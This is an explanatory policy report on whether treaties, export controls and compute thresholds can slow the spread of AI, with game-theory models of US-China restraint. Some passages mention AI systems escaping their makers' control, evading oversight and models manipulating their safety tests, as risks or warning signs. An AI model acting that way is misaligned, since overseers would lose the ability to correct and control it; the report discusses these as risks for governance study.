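# Whether International Agreements Can Contain the Spread of AI

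## What it would mean to contain AI

International control of artificial intelligence (AI) means governments deciding together how fast the technology develops, who may hold it and what they may do with it. States have tried this with other technologies for more than a century. The Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 set rules for conduct in war. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022) traces the larger ambition of regulating a technology's spread in peacetime to the atomic bomb of 1945. The Baruch Plan, an early proposal to put atomic energy under United Nations control, failed, but states later agreed to test bans and a non-proliferation treaty.

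In spring 2023, three founders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proposed an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for "superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. The UN Secretary-General backed the idea. Within a year the search for a single agency had faded, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and many analysts instead expected a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with none in charge of the others.

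The term "regime" comes from political science. Krasner's *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (1982) gives the standard definition of regimes as "principles, norms, rules, and decision-making procedures around which actor expectations converge" in some area of international relations. A regime is thus the rules, institutions and habits by which states jointly govern an issue, with or without a treaty. Levy, Young and Zürn, who surveyed environmental regimes, point out that nearly all of them include at least one formal agreement, but that informal norms also help govern the issue.

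A regime is also more than a bargain that suits everyone in the short term. Krasner cites the political scientist Robert Jervis, who did not count the mutual restraint of the Korean War as a regime because each side held back only out of short-term interest. Jervis also noted that few regimes exist in security. Krasner's explanation is that regimes cannot work where each state cares only about doing better than its rival, since no outcome then benefits both. Much of the dispute over containing AI is about whether it is such a case. A regime would have no basis if Washington and Beijing valued AI purely for the lead it gives one over the other, but it would have one if both also feared something that AI could do to both of them.

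### Prevention, denial and delay

Containment means preventing, limiting or delaying the development, spread or use of a technology. People who call for it want rather different things.

Some people want to prevent an AI capability from being developed at all, or at least until it is safe. The most detailed plan of this kind is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans large training runs, restricts research that makes AI more capable, and keeps every cluster of AI chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents under inspection. The H100 is a widely used AI chip from the American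 company Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. People could still use existing AI.

Others accept that the capability will exist and want to keep it from particular states or groups, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does with nuclear weapons. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) describes non-proliferation combined with norms about use as the only multilateral option with a strong precedent for powerful military technologies, though Emery-Xu and colleagues suspect that it would work less well for AI. This approach can fully succeed in keeping a technology from spreading and still do nothing about the countries that already have it. For example, export controls that kept every advanced chip out of China would not stop an American company from training a dangerous model in the United States.

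The remaining aim is to delay AI, so that everyone gets the capability eventually but later than they otherwise would. Delay may be more modest politically than a halt, but *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that governments would need largely the same machinery for either, because in both cases each state must be able to see what the others' chips are doing. Barnett also helped write the draft treaty and advocates keeping a halt possible, but this argument does not depend on wanting one.

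### Who controls development, possession and deployment

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a chain from AI to harm in which someone develops a capability, it becomes available to others, someone uses it, and the use does damage. An agreement could apply to development, possession or deployment, and different actors control what happens at each stage.

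AI is developed mostly by private companies. A small number of them decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it, as Chesterman (2026) stresses in *Architecture Without an Architect*. These companies depend on an extremely small number of suppliers for their chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the bottlenecks: TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Governments with authority over those suppliers can therefore influence AI development in countries where they have no authority.

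Possessing AI can mean holding chips or holding finished models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* gives a best guess that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together owned or rented fewer than 4 million of the about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. Google, Meta and many others had the rest. An agreement that bound only OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have missed about three quarters of the hardware.

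Deployment means using AI in products, firms and public services, as distinct from having a capable model. Developers and the cloud companies whose data centres run the models control deployment when they decide whom to serve. National regulators can ban a product in their own market without another government's agreement. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider nationally enforced standards promising for deployment, except where countries compete by relaxing them. Controlling development is harder because a sufficiently dangerous model endangers everyone, wherever it is built.

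### What goes into a model, and how it gets out

A model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or "weights", arranged in a particular structure. Training adjusts these numbers step by step as the model processes data, and the finished weights are stored as a file. Training requires data, algorithms (the methods by which the model learns) and computation. The total number of arithmetic operations used in training is called the training compute.

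Most proposals concentrate on chips because they are physical objects that are expensive, draw power and come from a few factories. The data, algorithms and weights are information, so anyone who has them can copy them at almost no cost. Barnett puts the weights of the leading open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that non-proliferation in AI usually refers to chips, but argues for extending it to weights, algorithmic secrets and data, mainly by tightening security inside the companies.

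Controls on chips are most effective before a model has been trained. According to Barnett, training a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a single cluster of a few chips can run it afterwards. A government also cannot prove that it has destroyed a model, because ordinary training scatters copies and partial copies across many machines, and nobody has found a way to show a suspicious rival that none remain.

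There are several ways for a capability to pass from its first developer to others:

- **Open release.** An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, copy and run. Publication lets outsiders study and improve the model, and it weakens the market power of a few firms. It is also practically irreversible, and Bernardi and colleagues note that small teams can cheaply strip out the safeguards.
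- **Theft and leaks.** In 2023 Meta gave researchers access to its Llama model on request, and someone put the weights online a week later.
- **Distillation.** A developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The weights of the stronger model never leave the building; the developer needs only enough of its answers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats this as a way to reach comparable capabilities with substantially less compute.
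- **Independent rediscovery.** Other teams work out the method themselves, helped by published research and by the knowledge that it can be done. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that 29 organisations had trained models with more compute than GPT-3, the OpenAI model that had once stood alone.
- **Rented computing.** A company with no chips of its own can train or run a model in someone else's data centre, possibly in another country, so that no hardware crosses a border.

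These routes call for different remedies. Chip controls don't directly prevent a leak, but they raise the cost of rediscovery and of running a stolen model for millions of users. Renting is the route governments could most easily turn to their advantage, because the chips stay in a known place under an identifiable owner. Barnett recommends steering small buyers towards cloud services for that reason. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reviews proposals to make cloud companies check who their customers are, as banks must, and notes that this is harder for everyday use of models, which involves many small automated requests, than for a big training job with one large, identifiable customer.

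### Why proposals count operations

A compute threshold is a level of training compute above which a rule applies. Training compute is the total number of operations in the whole training run, which people often confuse with a computer's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, a run of 10^25 operations would occupy about 53,000 of these chips for a week.

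| Rule or proposal | Threshold (operations) | What applies above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Developer must notify the government and share safety test results | Revoked |
| US AI Diffusion Framework | 10^26 | Model counts as "controlled" and faces further requirements | Unenforced; government moved to rescind it |
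| Draft treaty of Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | Training needs approval and monitoring | Proposal |
| Draft treaty of Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | Training is illegal | Proposal |

The training thresholds in these rows trigger very different rules. Scher and colleagues would ban training at a tenth of the scale at which the European Union starts to require risk assessments. Two open-weight models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, would both have exceeded their limit, at roughly 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues set the limit low on purpose because nobody knows what scale of training produces a dangerous capability. The Diffusion Framework, which Kumar and Manning discuss in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), was part of American export policy and did not last long enough to provide much evidence.

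Heim and Koessler give practical reasons for basing a threshold on the number of operations used in training. Training compute has tended to rise with capability. A developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas tests of what a model can do require the model to exist. An outside party such as a cloud provider can check it without learning trade secrets. And because compute is expensive, a threshold exempts small developers. The outside check matters most for a treaty, since a rule is of little use between rivals if only the developer can measure compliance.

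They recommend thresholds as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and warn against using them alone to decide what a developer must do. Later developments support that warning. Better algorithms lower the compute needed for a given capability, so a fixed threshold misses more and more of the models it was meant to catch. Distillation and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) also let developers stay under it. And more capability now comes from computation at run time, when a model can reason for longer or produce many answers and select the best. Ansari suggests that a capability that once needed 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24 in a system that uses more computation when it runs. None of the threshold rules that Ansari examined attached any duty to run-time computation. A treaty threshold would therefore need to be renegotiated regularly.

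### Treaties, export controls and promises

A treaty binds the states that ratify it. In its strongest form, which *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls "hard law", it combines legal obligations with an institution and a way to verify compliance. The nuclear and chemical weapons treaties have all three. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) notes that the Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, is binding but has no formal system for verifying compliance. Because companies build most AI, each government that joined an AI treaty would also have to turn its promise into domestic law that binds them.

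States that make a product can agree on who may buy it without the consent of the countries they exclude, and each enforces these export controls through its own licensing law. Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) propose a version in which an international body would certify countries whose AI rules meet a common standard, and members could refuse to sell specialised hardware to the others. Such controls are quick to adopt and rely on a real bottleneck in supply, but they last only while the suppliers keep cooperating and the buyers cannot make the product themselves. A single election can also undo them, as happened to the Diffusion Framework.

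Breaking a voluntary commitment carries no legal penalty. Seven leading AI companies made such commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023, agreeing to safeguards that included security testing. Most international rules on AI are non-binding too. Chesterman notes that in the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024, governments commit to making their own digital laws comply with international law but only "call on" technology companies to respect human rights. Non-binding norms can become binding, as human rights norms did in the twentieth century, but that took decades.

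### How much delay is enough

Few technologies stay contained forever, so a regime is better judged by what people can do with the time it gains than by whether containment is permanent. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls the time between a capability appearing in frontier models and reaching everyone else an "adaptation buffer". During this time, people know what bad actors will soon be able to do and can build defences. Toner offers the buffer as an alternative to trying to stop the spread, but the two ideas are compatible because a regime that slows the spread makes the buffer longer.

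A regime succeeds, then, if it delays a harmful capability or use for longer than societies need to prepare for it. Bernardi and colleagues describe a criminal who uses AI to write convincing fraudulent emails to a company's staff. The company can make the staff's contact details harder to find, train them to recognise the messages, restrict access to sensitive files, and limit the damage from whatever the criminal steals. Measures like these might take months. For superintelligence, Scher and colleagues think that preparation means working out how to make such a system safe, and that this could take decades. A two-year delay could therefore be ample for the emails but nearly useless for superintelligence.

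## The optimistic and pessimistic cases and what each assumes

People disagree about whether an agreement could delay the spread of AI by even two years. Pessimists expect AI to spread whatever governments sign, because it is so useful and so easy to copy. Optimists think governments already have the means to slow it and lack only the will. Some writers would rather put the effort into living with AI more safely, and others object to restrictions because of who would impose them. Much of the disagreement is over five assumptions, about inputs, actors, detection, motives and delay.

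### Why AI might spread regardless

The best-known pessimist is Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind who now runs Microsoft AI. His book *The Coming Wave* (2023) argues that general-purpose technologies have nearly always spread, with nuclear weapons as a partial exception. Suleyman (2025), in *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman’s The Coming Wave*, attributes this partly to inventors losing control of an invention once other people can copy and adapt it. Edison meant the phonograph for recording people's thoughts and was horrified when most buyers just wanted music. Suleyman uses "containment" to mean the ability to control, limit or, if necessary, close down a technology at any stage, which is far more than an export ban or a delay would achieve.

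AI looks especially hard to contain in that sense because it is useful in almost every industry, improves quickly while getting cheaper, and could let a small group do great damage. According to *AI's Wave*, a review by Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs in Issues in Science and Technology, about three quarters of Suleyman's book argues that containment is impossible. Suleyman then insists that it must be possible and lists ten steps towards it, including a huge safety research programme, audits, treaties, and perhaps export controls to buy time. So he is pessimistic about stopping the spread of AI permanently, but not about slowing it.

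Mitcham and Fuchs found Suleyman's steps naive. He calls for an "Apollo program" on safety, and they reply that landing on the moon was a far better-defined problem than making AI safe across many countries, which they compare to ending poverty. They also doubt that any nation or international body could detect and prevent dangerous AI development everywhere.

*The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom* challenges the historical premise by listing technologies that societies have slowed despite excitement about them: human gene editing, nuclear power, radiological weapons, geoengineering, and genetically modified crops in Europe. These cases show that spread is not automatic, but AI is harder to contain. European resistance to modified crops limited their use in Europe, while farmers elsewhere kept planting them. A country that declines to edit embryos gives up little to its rivals, whereas one that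 gives up advanced AI might lose income and military power.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) gives three reasons why the nuclear exception would not carry over:

- **Generality.** The use of nuclear technology that matters most to states is the bomb, whereas AI has commercial and military uses almost everywhere.
- **No excludable input.** A bomb requires plutonium or enriched uranium. Chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, but rivals can learn to make them in time, and better algorithms reduce the number needed.
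- **Continuous value.** Even a crude first bomb transforms a state's position. The value of AI rises gradually with its quality, so a second-best model is still well worth having.

The last difference is a problem for any agreement that focuses on the frontier. If open models that trail the leaders are good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies, controlling a handful of companies will leave most uses of AI uncontrolled. The article instead recommends standards for particular uses, like those that already govern medicines, aviation and telecommunications.

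The article does concede that superintelligence might give a lasting advantage to whoever builds it first, which would make its value more like that of the bomb, and that export controls give the controlling country some time. Optimists worry mainly about superintelligence and mostly ask for time, so the article is a better argument against trying to keep ordinary AI scarce than against slowing frontier development.

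### Why AI is hard to count and cap

Arms control inspectors count missiles and check the total against a ceiling. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that AI is an industrial capability and offers nothing comparable to count. The same model can write a legal brief and then a fraudulent email campaign, and an inspector would see no change in the inventory. Dodge and Hochberg disclose that the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument, and that they then edited it.

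They also assume that China would sign an agreement and cheat, while the rule of law would make American companies comply. They conclude that the United States should act alone and deny China chips, chipmaking tools, software, cloud access and talent. They cite estimates that the West's control of these bottlenecks has a half-life of five to ten years.

Dodge and Hochberg say that inspectors could not verify limits on computing power, yet they rely on customs officers and prosecutors to track the same chips, and they admit that present enforcement lets some through. The best defence of their position is that denial can work even when some chips get through. A few thousand smuggled chips raise China's capacity slightly and leave most of the American lead intact, whereas under a treaty the same chips could convince Washington that China was secretly racing. But denial may also make a treaty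 harder to reach. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the American campaign to slow Chinese companies has impeded work on an international safety framework.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so anyone checking a limit would have to look deep into a rival's economic and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI distinguishable, for example through watermarks or separate hardware. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid being shut out of lucrative markets. The cartel would make military uses easier to monitor, but it would not by itself slow the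 development of AI.

### The case that the means already exist

Scher and colleagues think their draft treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. Governments could trace AI chips, and perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the relevant research. The United States and China could together attract or pressure nearly every other state. Political will is missing, but Scher and colleagues expect it to appear if leaders come to understand the danger, since even a 10% chance of human extinction ought to be enough to persuade them.

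This argument weakens the longer governments wait. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 14 of the same chips in six years, fewer than the 16 H100-equivalents that their treaty would leave outside monitored facilities. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite a finding that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of progress at once. They would therefore restrict research as well as chips, though they acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

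AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) relies more on people than on devices. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, with access to the staff, code and computing records. They would learn trade secrets, but the article argues that this would do little additional harm because spies and departing employees already take those secrets. That may be true now, but it becomes less true as companies improve their security, which many people who want to contain the spread of AI are also calling for.

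One such plan is "Superintelligence Strategy" (Hendrycks and colleagues, March 2025). *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history, describes the plan's three parts. First, the United States would strengthen its own AI industry. Second, it would keep dangerous AI away from rogue actors by securing chips, protecting model weights and building in technical safeguards against misuse. Third, the great powers would deter one another from seeking dominance through "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which a state that tried to build superintelligence could expect its rivals to sabotage the project through anything from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres.

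This form of restraint needs no signed agreement, but governments must see a rival's project in time and judge it correctly. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, regardless of what the technology can do. A government could attack a harmless project out of fear. Mueller also notes that the victim of covert sabotage may not know whom to punish, which makes sabotage harder to deter.

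Shlomit Wagman, who led international work against the financing of ISIS, does not expect Washington and Beijing to trust each other, but argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that a pact could work anyway. The two governments disagree about censorship, surveillance and military use, but neither gains if AI evades human oversight or helps someone cause a biological catastrophe. They could therefore agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in AI research done by AI on its own, or more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their safety tests. If the signs showed that dangerous capabilities were approaching faster than safeguards, specified kinds of development would slow or pause. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible, and aims to make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that complying is the better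 choice.

Wagman (2026), in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, recommends copying the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Experts review how well countries meet the standards, and countries that fall short face consequences. More than 120 countries have adopted its framework for cryptocurrencies, and none of this required decades of treaty ratification. Wagman considers an understanding between the United States and China essential but not sufficient, and wants a broader coalition such as the G20 behind it.

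Financial pressure works best on countries that need foreign banks more than the banks need them. It would be much harder to apply to the United States or China, whose compliance matters most. Scher and colleagues would not wait for warning signs. They set their limits low because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Wagman wants restrictions to take effect early, but that requires knowing which warning signs come first.

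### Adaptation instead of restriction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are sceptical of trying to contain the spread of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they make resilience their main approach to catastrophic risk and argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse. Their later essay for the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, notes that nuclear non-proliferation has required a permanent agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. That effort was at least somewhat enforceable because bombs depend on enriched uranium. They regard non-proliferation of AI as brittle because it relies on a single bottleneck, and anyone who gets around it faces no further barrier. With many separate defences, an attacker who gets past one still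 has to deal with the rest.

Toner begins with a common argument for restriction, that AI that is very good at coding and science could help people hack critical infrastructure or make biological weapons, and that there are enough terrorists in the world that someone would try. Toner takes the threat seriously but considers preparing during the adaptation buffer more realistic and less authoritarian than non-proliferation. The worry about authoritarianism follows from the falling cost of AI. If a dangerous capability eventually fits on a home computer, a government that wants to prevent it has to watch people's homes. Scher and colleagues themselves doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and say that trying would be morally undesirable.

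Critics raise two objections to the case for adaptation. Some technologies, perhaps including biological weapons, favour the attacker, so there may be no affordable defence against them. And even where defenders can eventually win, attackers may get capable AI before vulnerable systems are repaired. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress has strict speed limits. If the paper is right, societies will have much less time to adapt than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

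People can judge the same delay very differently. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its then-unreleased model Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser. The company gave a select group of defenders access first. Dodge and Hochberg treat this as a failure of containment because it only delayed the spread of an offensive capability. On Toner's view, a society should want a delay that lets defenders repair their software.

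Bernardi and colleagues warn that restricting AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones, but they propose adaptation as a complement to restriction.

### Who would gain from restriction

Another objection is that restriction would entrench whoever already leads. Hatz notes that a club of technologically advanced states that controls who gets the inputs could deepen the divide between countries, and that critics have said the same of the nuclear regime. Lee, in *Why the U.S. and China can’t hit the brakes on AI*, suspects that some companies calling for restraint may also be protecting their position, since barriers raised before latecomers arrive favour incumbents. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, would start from a scientific consensus open to all countries instead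 of leaving the rules to a small group of heads of state and technology executives.

This is a practical problem as well as a question of justice. A state that had no say in the rules has little reason to help enforce them, and it has a strong reason to make its own chips if the rules cut off its supply. Hatz cites a study by Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to cement American nuclear dominance. They warn that a plan that locks in one country's lead in AI will look unfair to its rivals.

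Dodge and Hochberg suspect the opposite. They think China favours international rules because it is behind and would use a slowdown to catch up. Either side could be right, depending on the terms. A ban on selling chips to latecomers preserves the leader's advantage, but a ceiling on training that applies to everyone lets the others catch up while the leader waits. Scher and colleagues accept this and list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan. The objection about entrenchment is therefore strongest against export clubs. It still applies, less strongly, to a common ceiling, because the United States and China would initially be the only members of the council in charge of the treaty Scher and colleagues propose.

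Defenders of a club can point to what it would offer countries that join. Under O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, as Hatz describes it, members would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI broadly, and jointly restrict supplies to countries that stayed out. Some critics think the benefits matter more than the treaty. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that most American allies went without nuclear weapons because they trusted the United States to defend them. An AI agreement would have to offer something nearly as valuable to countries that could otherwise build their own models.

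### The five assumptions

The assumptions on which these writers divide are the following:

1. **Scarce input.** Building a dangerous capability will continue to require large quantities of a physical input that only a few suppliers make.
2. **Few actors.** If a small number of states and companies hold back, nobody else will reach the capability while the agreement lasts.
3. **Timely detection.** The other parties will discover a serious violation before the violator has the forbidden capability.
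4. **Preference for mutual restraint.** The major powers would each rather have everyone hold back than have everyone race.
5. **Value of delay.** A capability that arrives later does less harm, even if it eventually spreads to everyone.

Evidence could undermine any of these assumptions. The scarce-input assumption fails if someone trains a dangerous model on too few chips to monitor. Scher and colleagues provided a rough test of the few-actors assumption in 2025. They estimated that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that an agreement between the United States and China alone might hold for a couple of years before someone else caught up.

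A government deciding whether to cheat on an agreement will weigh the gain against the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. That expected penalty can deter it from breaking a banking rule. But a government that built superintelligence by cheating might be too powerful for anyone to punish, so the cheating has to be detected before then.

Countries can prefer mutual restraint without trusting each other. Lee describes the relationship between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would be better off cooperating but neither dares to slow down first. Lee also thinks Beijing has its own reasons for restraint, since AI that hacked state institutions or spread disorder would threaten its control. Others doubt that the preference for restraint exists. Chatham House, a London research institute, sees no American incentive to constrain the industry and thinks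 durable governance may emerge only after a crisis. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* considers it a fragile assumption that the world still has the political capacity to stop.

In *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the Greek version of a *Foreign Affairs* essay, Trager (2026) sees little hope for now of a binding treaty on the pace of AI and proposes an international standards body instead. According to the AI Frontiers article on whole-lab inspection, the political will is indeed missing but could appear quickly, for instance if AI caused mass unemployment or put weapons of mass destruction within reach of many more people.

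In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps questions the value of delay. She argues that the most dangerous time may be the uncertain period before artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), when each state has to guess how far its rivals have got. A faster and more open race would shorten that period. Miles Brundage replies in the same volume that racing makes companies and governments cut corners on safety, and that the consequences get worse as AI becomes more capable. Their disagreement is partly about secrecy, because a slowdown with inspectors would reduce the uncertainty that worries Kreps, but one without them could prolong it.

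The table shows which assumptions each position needs and which it disputes. A dash means that the position does not depend on the assumption.

| Position | Scarce input | Few actors | Timely detection | Preference for mutual restraint | Value of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt by treaty (Scher and colleagues) | Needs | Needs | Needs | Needs | Needs |
| Inspectors inside companies (AI Frontiers) | Needs, to find hidden projects | Needs | Needs | Needs | Needs |
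| Agreed brakes (Wagman) | Needs in part | Disputes; wants a broad coalition | Needs | Needs, for catastrophic risks | Needs |
| "Superintelligence Strategy" | Needs | Needs | Needs | Relies on threats instead | Needs |
| Denial by the United States (Dodge and Hochberg) | Needs, for some years | Needs | Disputes | Disputes | Needs |
| Slowing the spread (Suleyman) | Needs, for export controls | Disputes in the long run | Needs, for audits | Needs, for treaties | Needs |
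| Cartel for military AI (Vaynman and Volpe) | — | Needs | Needs, for military uses | Needs in part | — |
| Standards for each sector (AI Frontiers) | Disputes | Disputes | — | — | — |
| Resilience (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Disputes | Disputes | — | — | — |
| Adaptation buffers (Toner) | — | — | — | — | Needs |
| Fairness objection (Finlay, Lee) | — | Disputes | — | — | — |

A halt requires all five assumptions to be true, so a critic needs to refute only one. If each had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, there would be only about a one-in-three chance that all five were true. But they are not independent, because governments that strongly preferred restraint would let in more inspectors, which would improve detection, and would press harder on countries outside the agreement. A frightening accident could therefore make several assumptions more plausible at once.

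## Game theory and experiments on collective restraint

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show which preferences would let an agreement survive. It can also show how much harder an agreement is to sustain when cheating is detected slowly or more states take part. But theory alone cannot tell us whether the US and Chinese governments would each prefer that everyone hold back.

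### The same agreement in two games

Suppose two states each choose either to keep AI development under an agreed limit (hold back) or to race. In the prisoner's dilemma, each does best by racing while the other holds back. The first number in each cell is state A's payoff and the second is state B's.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
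| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If government B holds back, government A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A does better by racing either way, and so does B. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Signing a treaty alone does not change this, because each government would want to break it even if it were certain that the other would comply.

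The stag hunt is named after Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, while any of them can leave and catch a hare alone. Swapping the 3s and 5s in the first table produces this game.

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here A does best by matching the other side's choice, whether that is restraint or racing. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both Nash equilibria, meaning neither side gains by changing its own choice alone. The treaty can hold because neither side wants to break it while the other complies.

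Even in a stag hunt, fear that the other side will race can prevent mutual restraint. If A thinks that B will hold back with probability p, A's expected payoff is 5p from restraint and 3p + (1 − p) from racing, so restraint is better only if p is above one third. Inspectors in a stag hunt only need to reassure each side that the other is holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma that reassurance doesn't help, and somebody has to penalize cheating.

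### Is superintelligence a stag hunt?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, which they call a "trust dilemma". They start from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, know this, and care above all about survival.

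Katzke and Futerman argue that racing to build an AI system able to overpower armies would itself threaten a country's survival. A nuclear-armed rival that saw the project coming might attack. If the system's makers lost control of it, it would be as dangerous to them as to their rivals, and whoever did control it could overthrow their own country's constitution. A rational government would therefore race only if it expected others to.

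In Katzke and Futerman's example, both states get 10 from mutual restraint and 1 from a mutual race, while a lone racer gets 2 and the state it leaves behind gets 0. (Their table fits their description only if each cell lists the column player's payoff first.) With these numbers, a state should hold back if it is just 11% confident that the other will. That is why they think verification could be good enough even if it is far from perfect.

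The 11% figure depends heavily on the payoff of 0 for the state left behind. If superintelligence gives a decisive advantage, that state is at its rival's mercy, which Katzke and Futerman themselves treat as a worst-case outcome. Changing the 0 to −10 raises the required confidence to 58%, and changing it to −50 raises it to 86%. Verification would then have to be good. A government that is sure it can control superintelligence may also prefer winning to mutual restraint, which turns the game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

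Another of their examples shows how a state that fears superintelligence might build it anyway. The United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it goes ahead. If it stops, it sees a 20% chance that China will go ahead, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it builds. Inspections that cut the 20% to below 10% would reverse the decision without changing what either government wants.

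*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates when each kind of game applies. Each of two states either pauses or races. A racing state is more likely to win, but if it wins, its system has a 15% chance of escaping control. Winning safely is worth 1, and a loss of control lowers each state's payoff by C. The table applies the paper's formulas to four situations.

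| Situation | A mutual pause can hold if C is above | Both pause whatever the other does if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals, winner takes all | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Equal rivals, loser still gets 0.3 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Equal rivals, winner takes all, technology twice as uncertain | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Winner takes all, leader has an 88% chance if both make the same choice | 3.6 | 16.4 |

In the first three rows, the states are in a stag hunt when C is between the two thresholds, and they race when it is below the lower one. In the last row, the lagging state determines both thresholds. The leader would join a mutual pause at any positive C because it will probably win anyway, but the lagging state would give up its chance to overtake only if it thought disaster was at least 3.6 times as bad as winning is good.

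Human extinction would exceed any of these thresholds, so the result depends on whether governments believe in the danger. The 15% comes from surveys of researchers. For equal rivals in a winner-takes-all race, lowering it to 2% would raise the first threshold from 1.6 to 3.5. Roussel and colleagues cite opinion polls, open letters and new national safety institutes as signs that the perceived harm is rising. These show growing concern, but a government can found an institute and still think that winning is worth the risk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case for cooperation in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly depends on the leading nations coming to understand the risks of a race.

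### Cheating that nobody sees for a while

Governments deal with each other repeatedly, which can sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a state receives T = 5 for racing alone, R = 3 if both hold back, P = 1 if both race and S = 0 for holding back alone. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight a state gives to the next period relative to this one. Suppose also that each state holds back until it sees the other race, and then races forever.

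A state that keeps the agreement gets 3 in every period, worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. A cheat gets 5 once and then 1 in every later period, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good if

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

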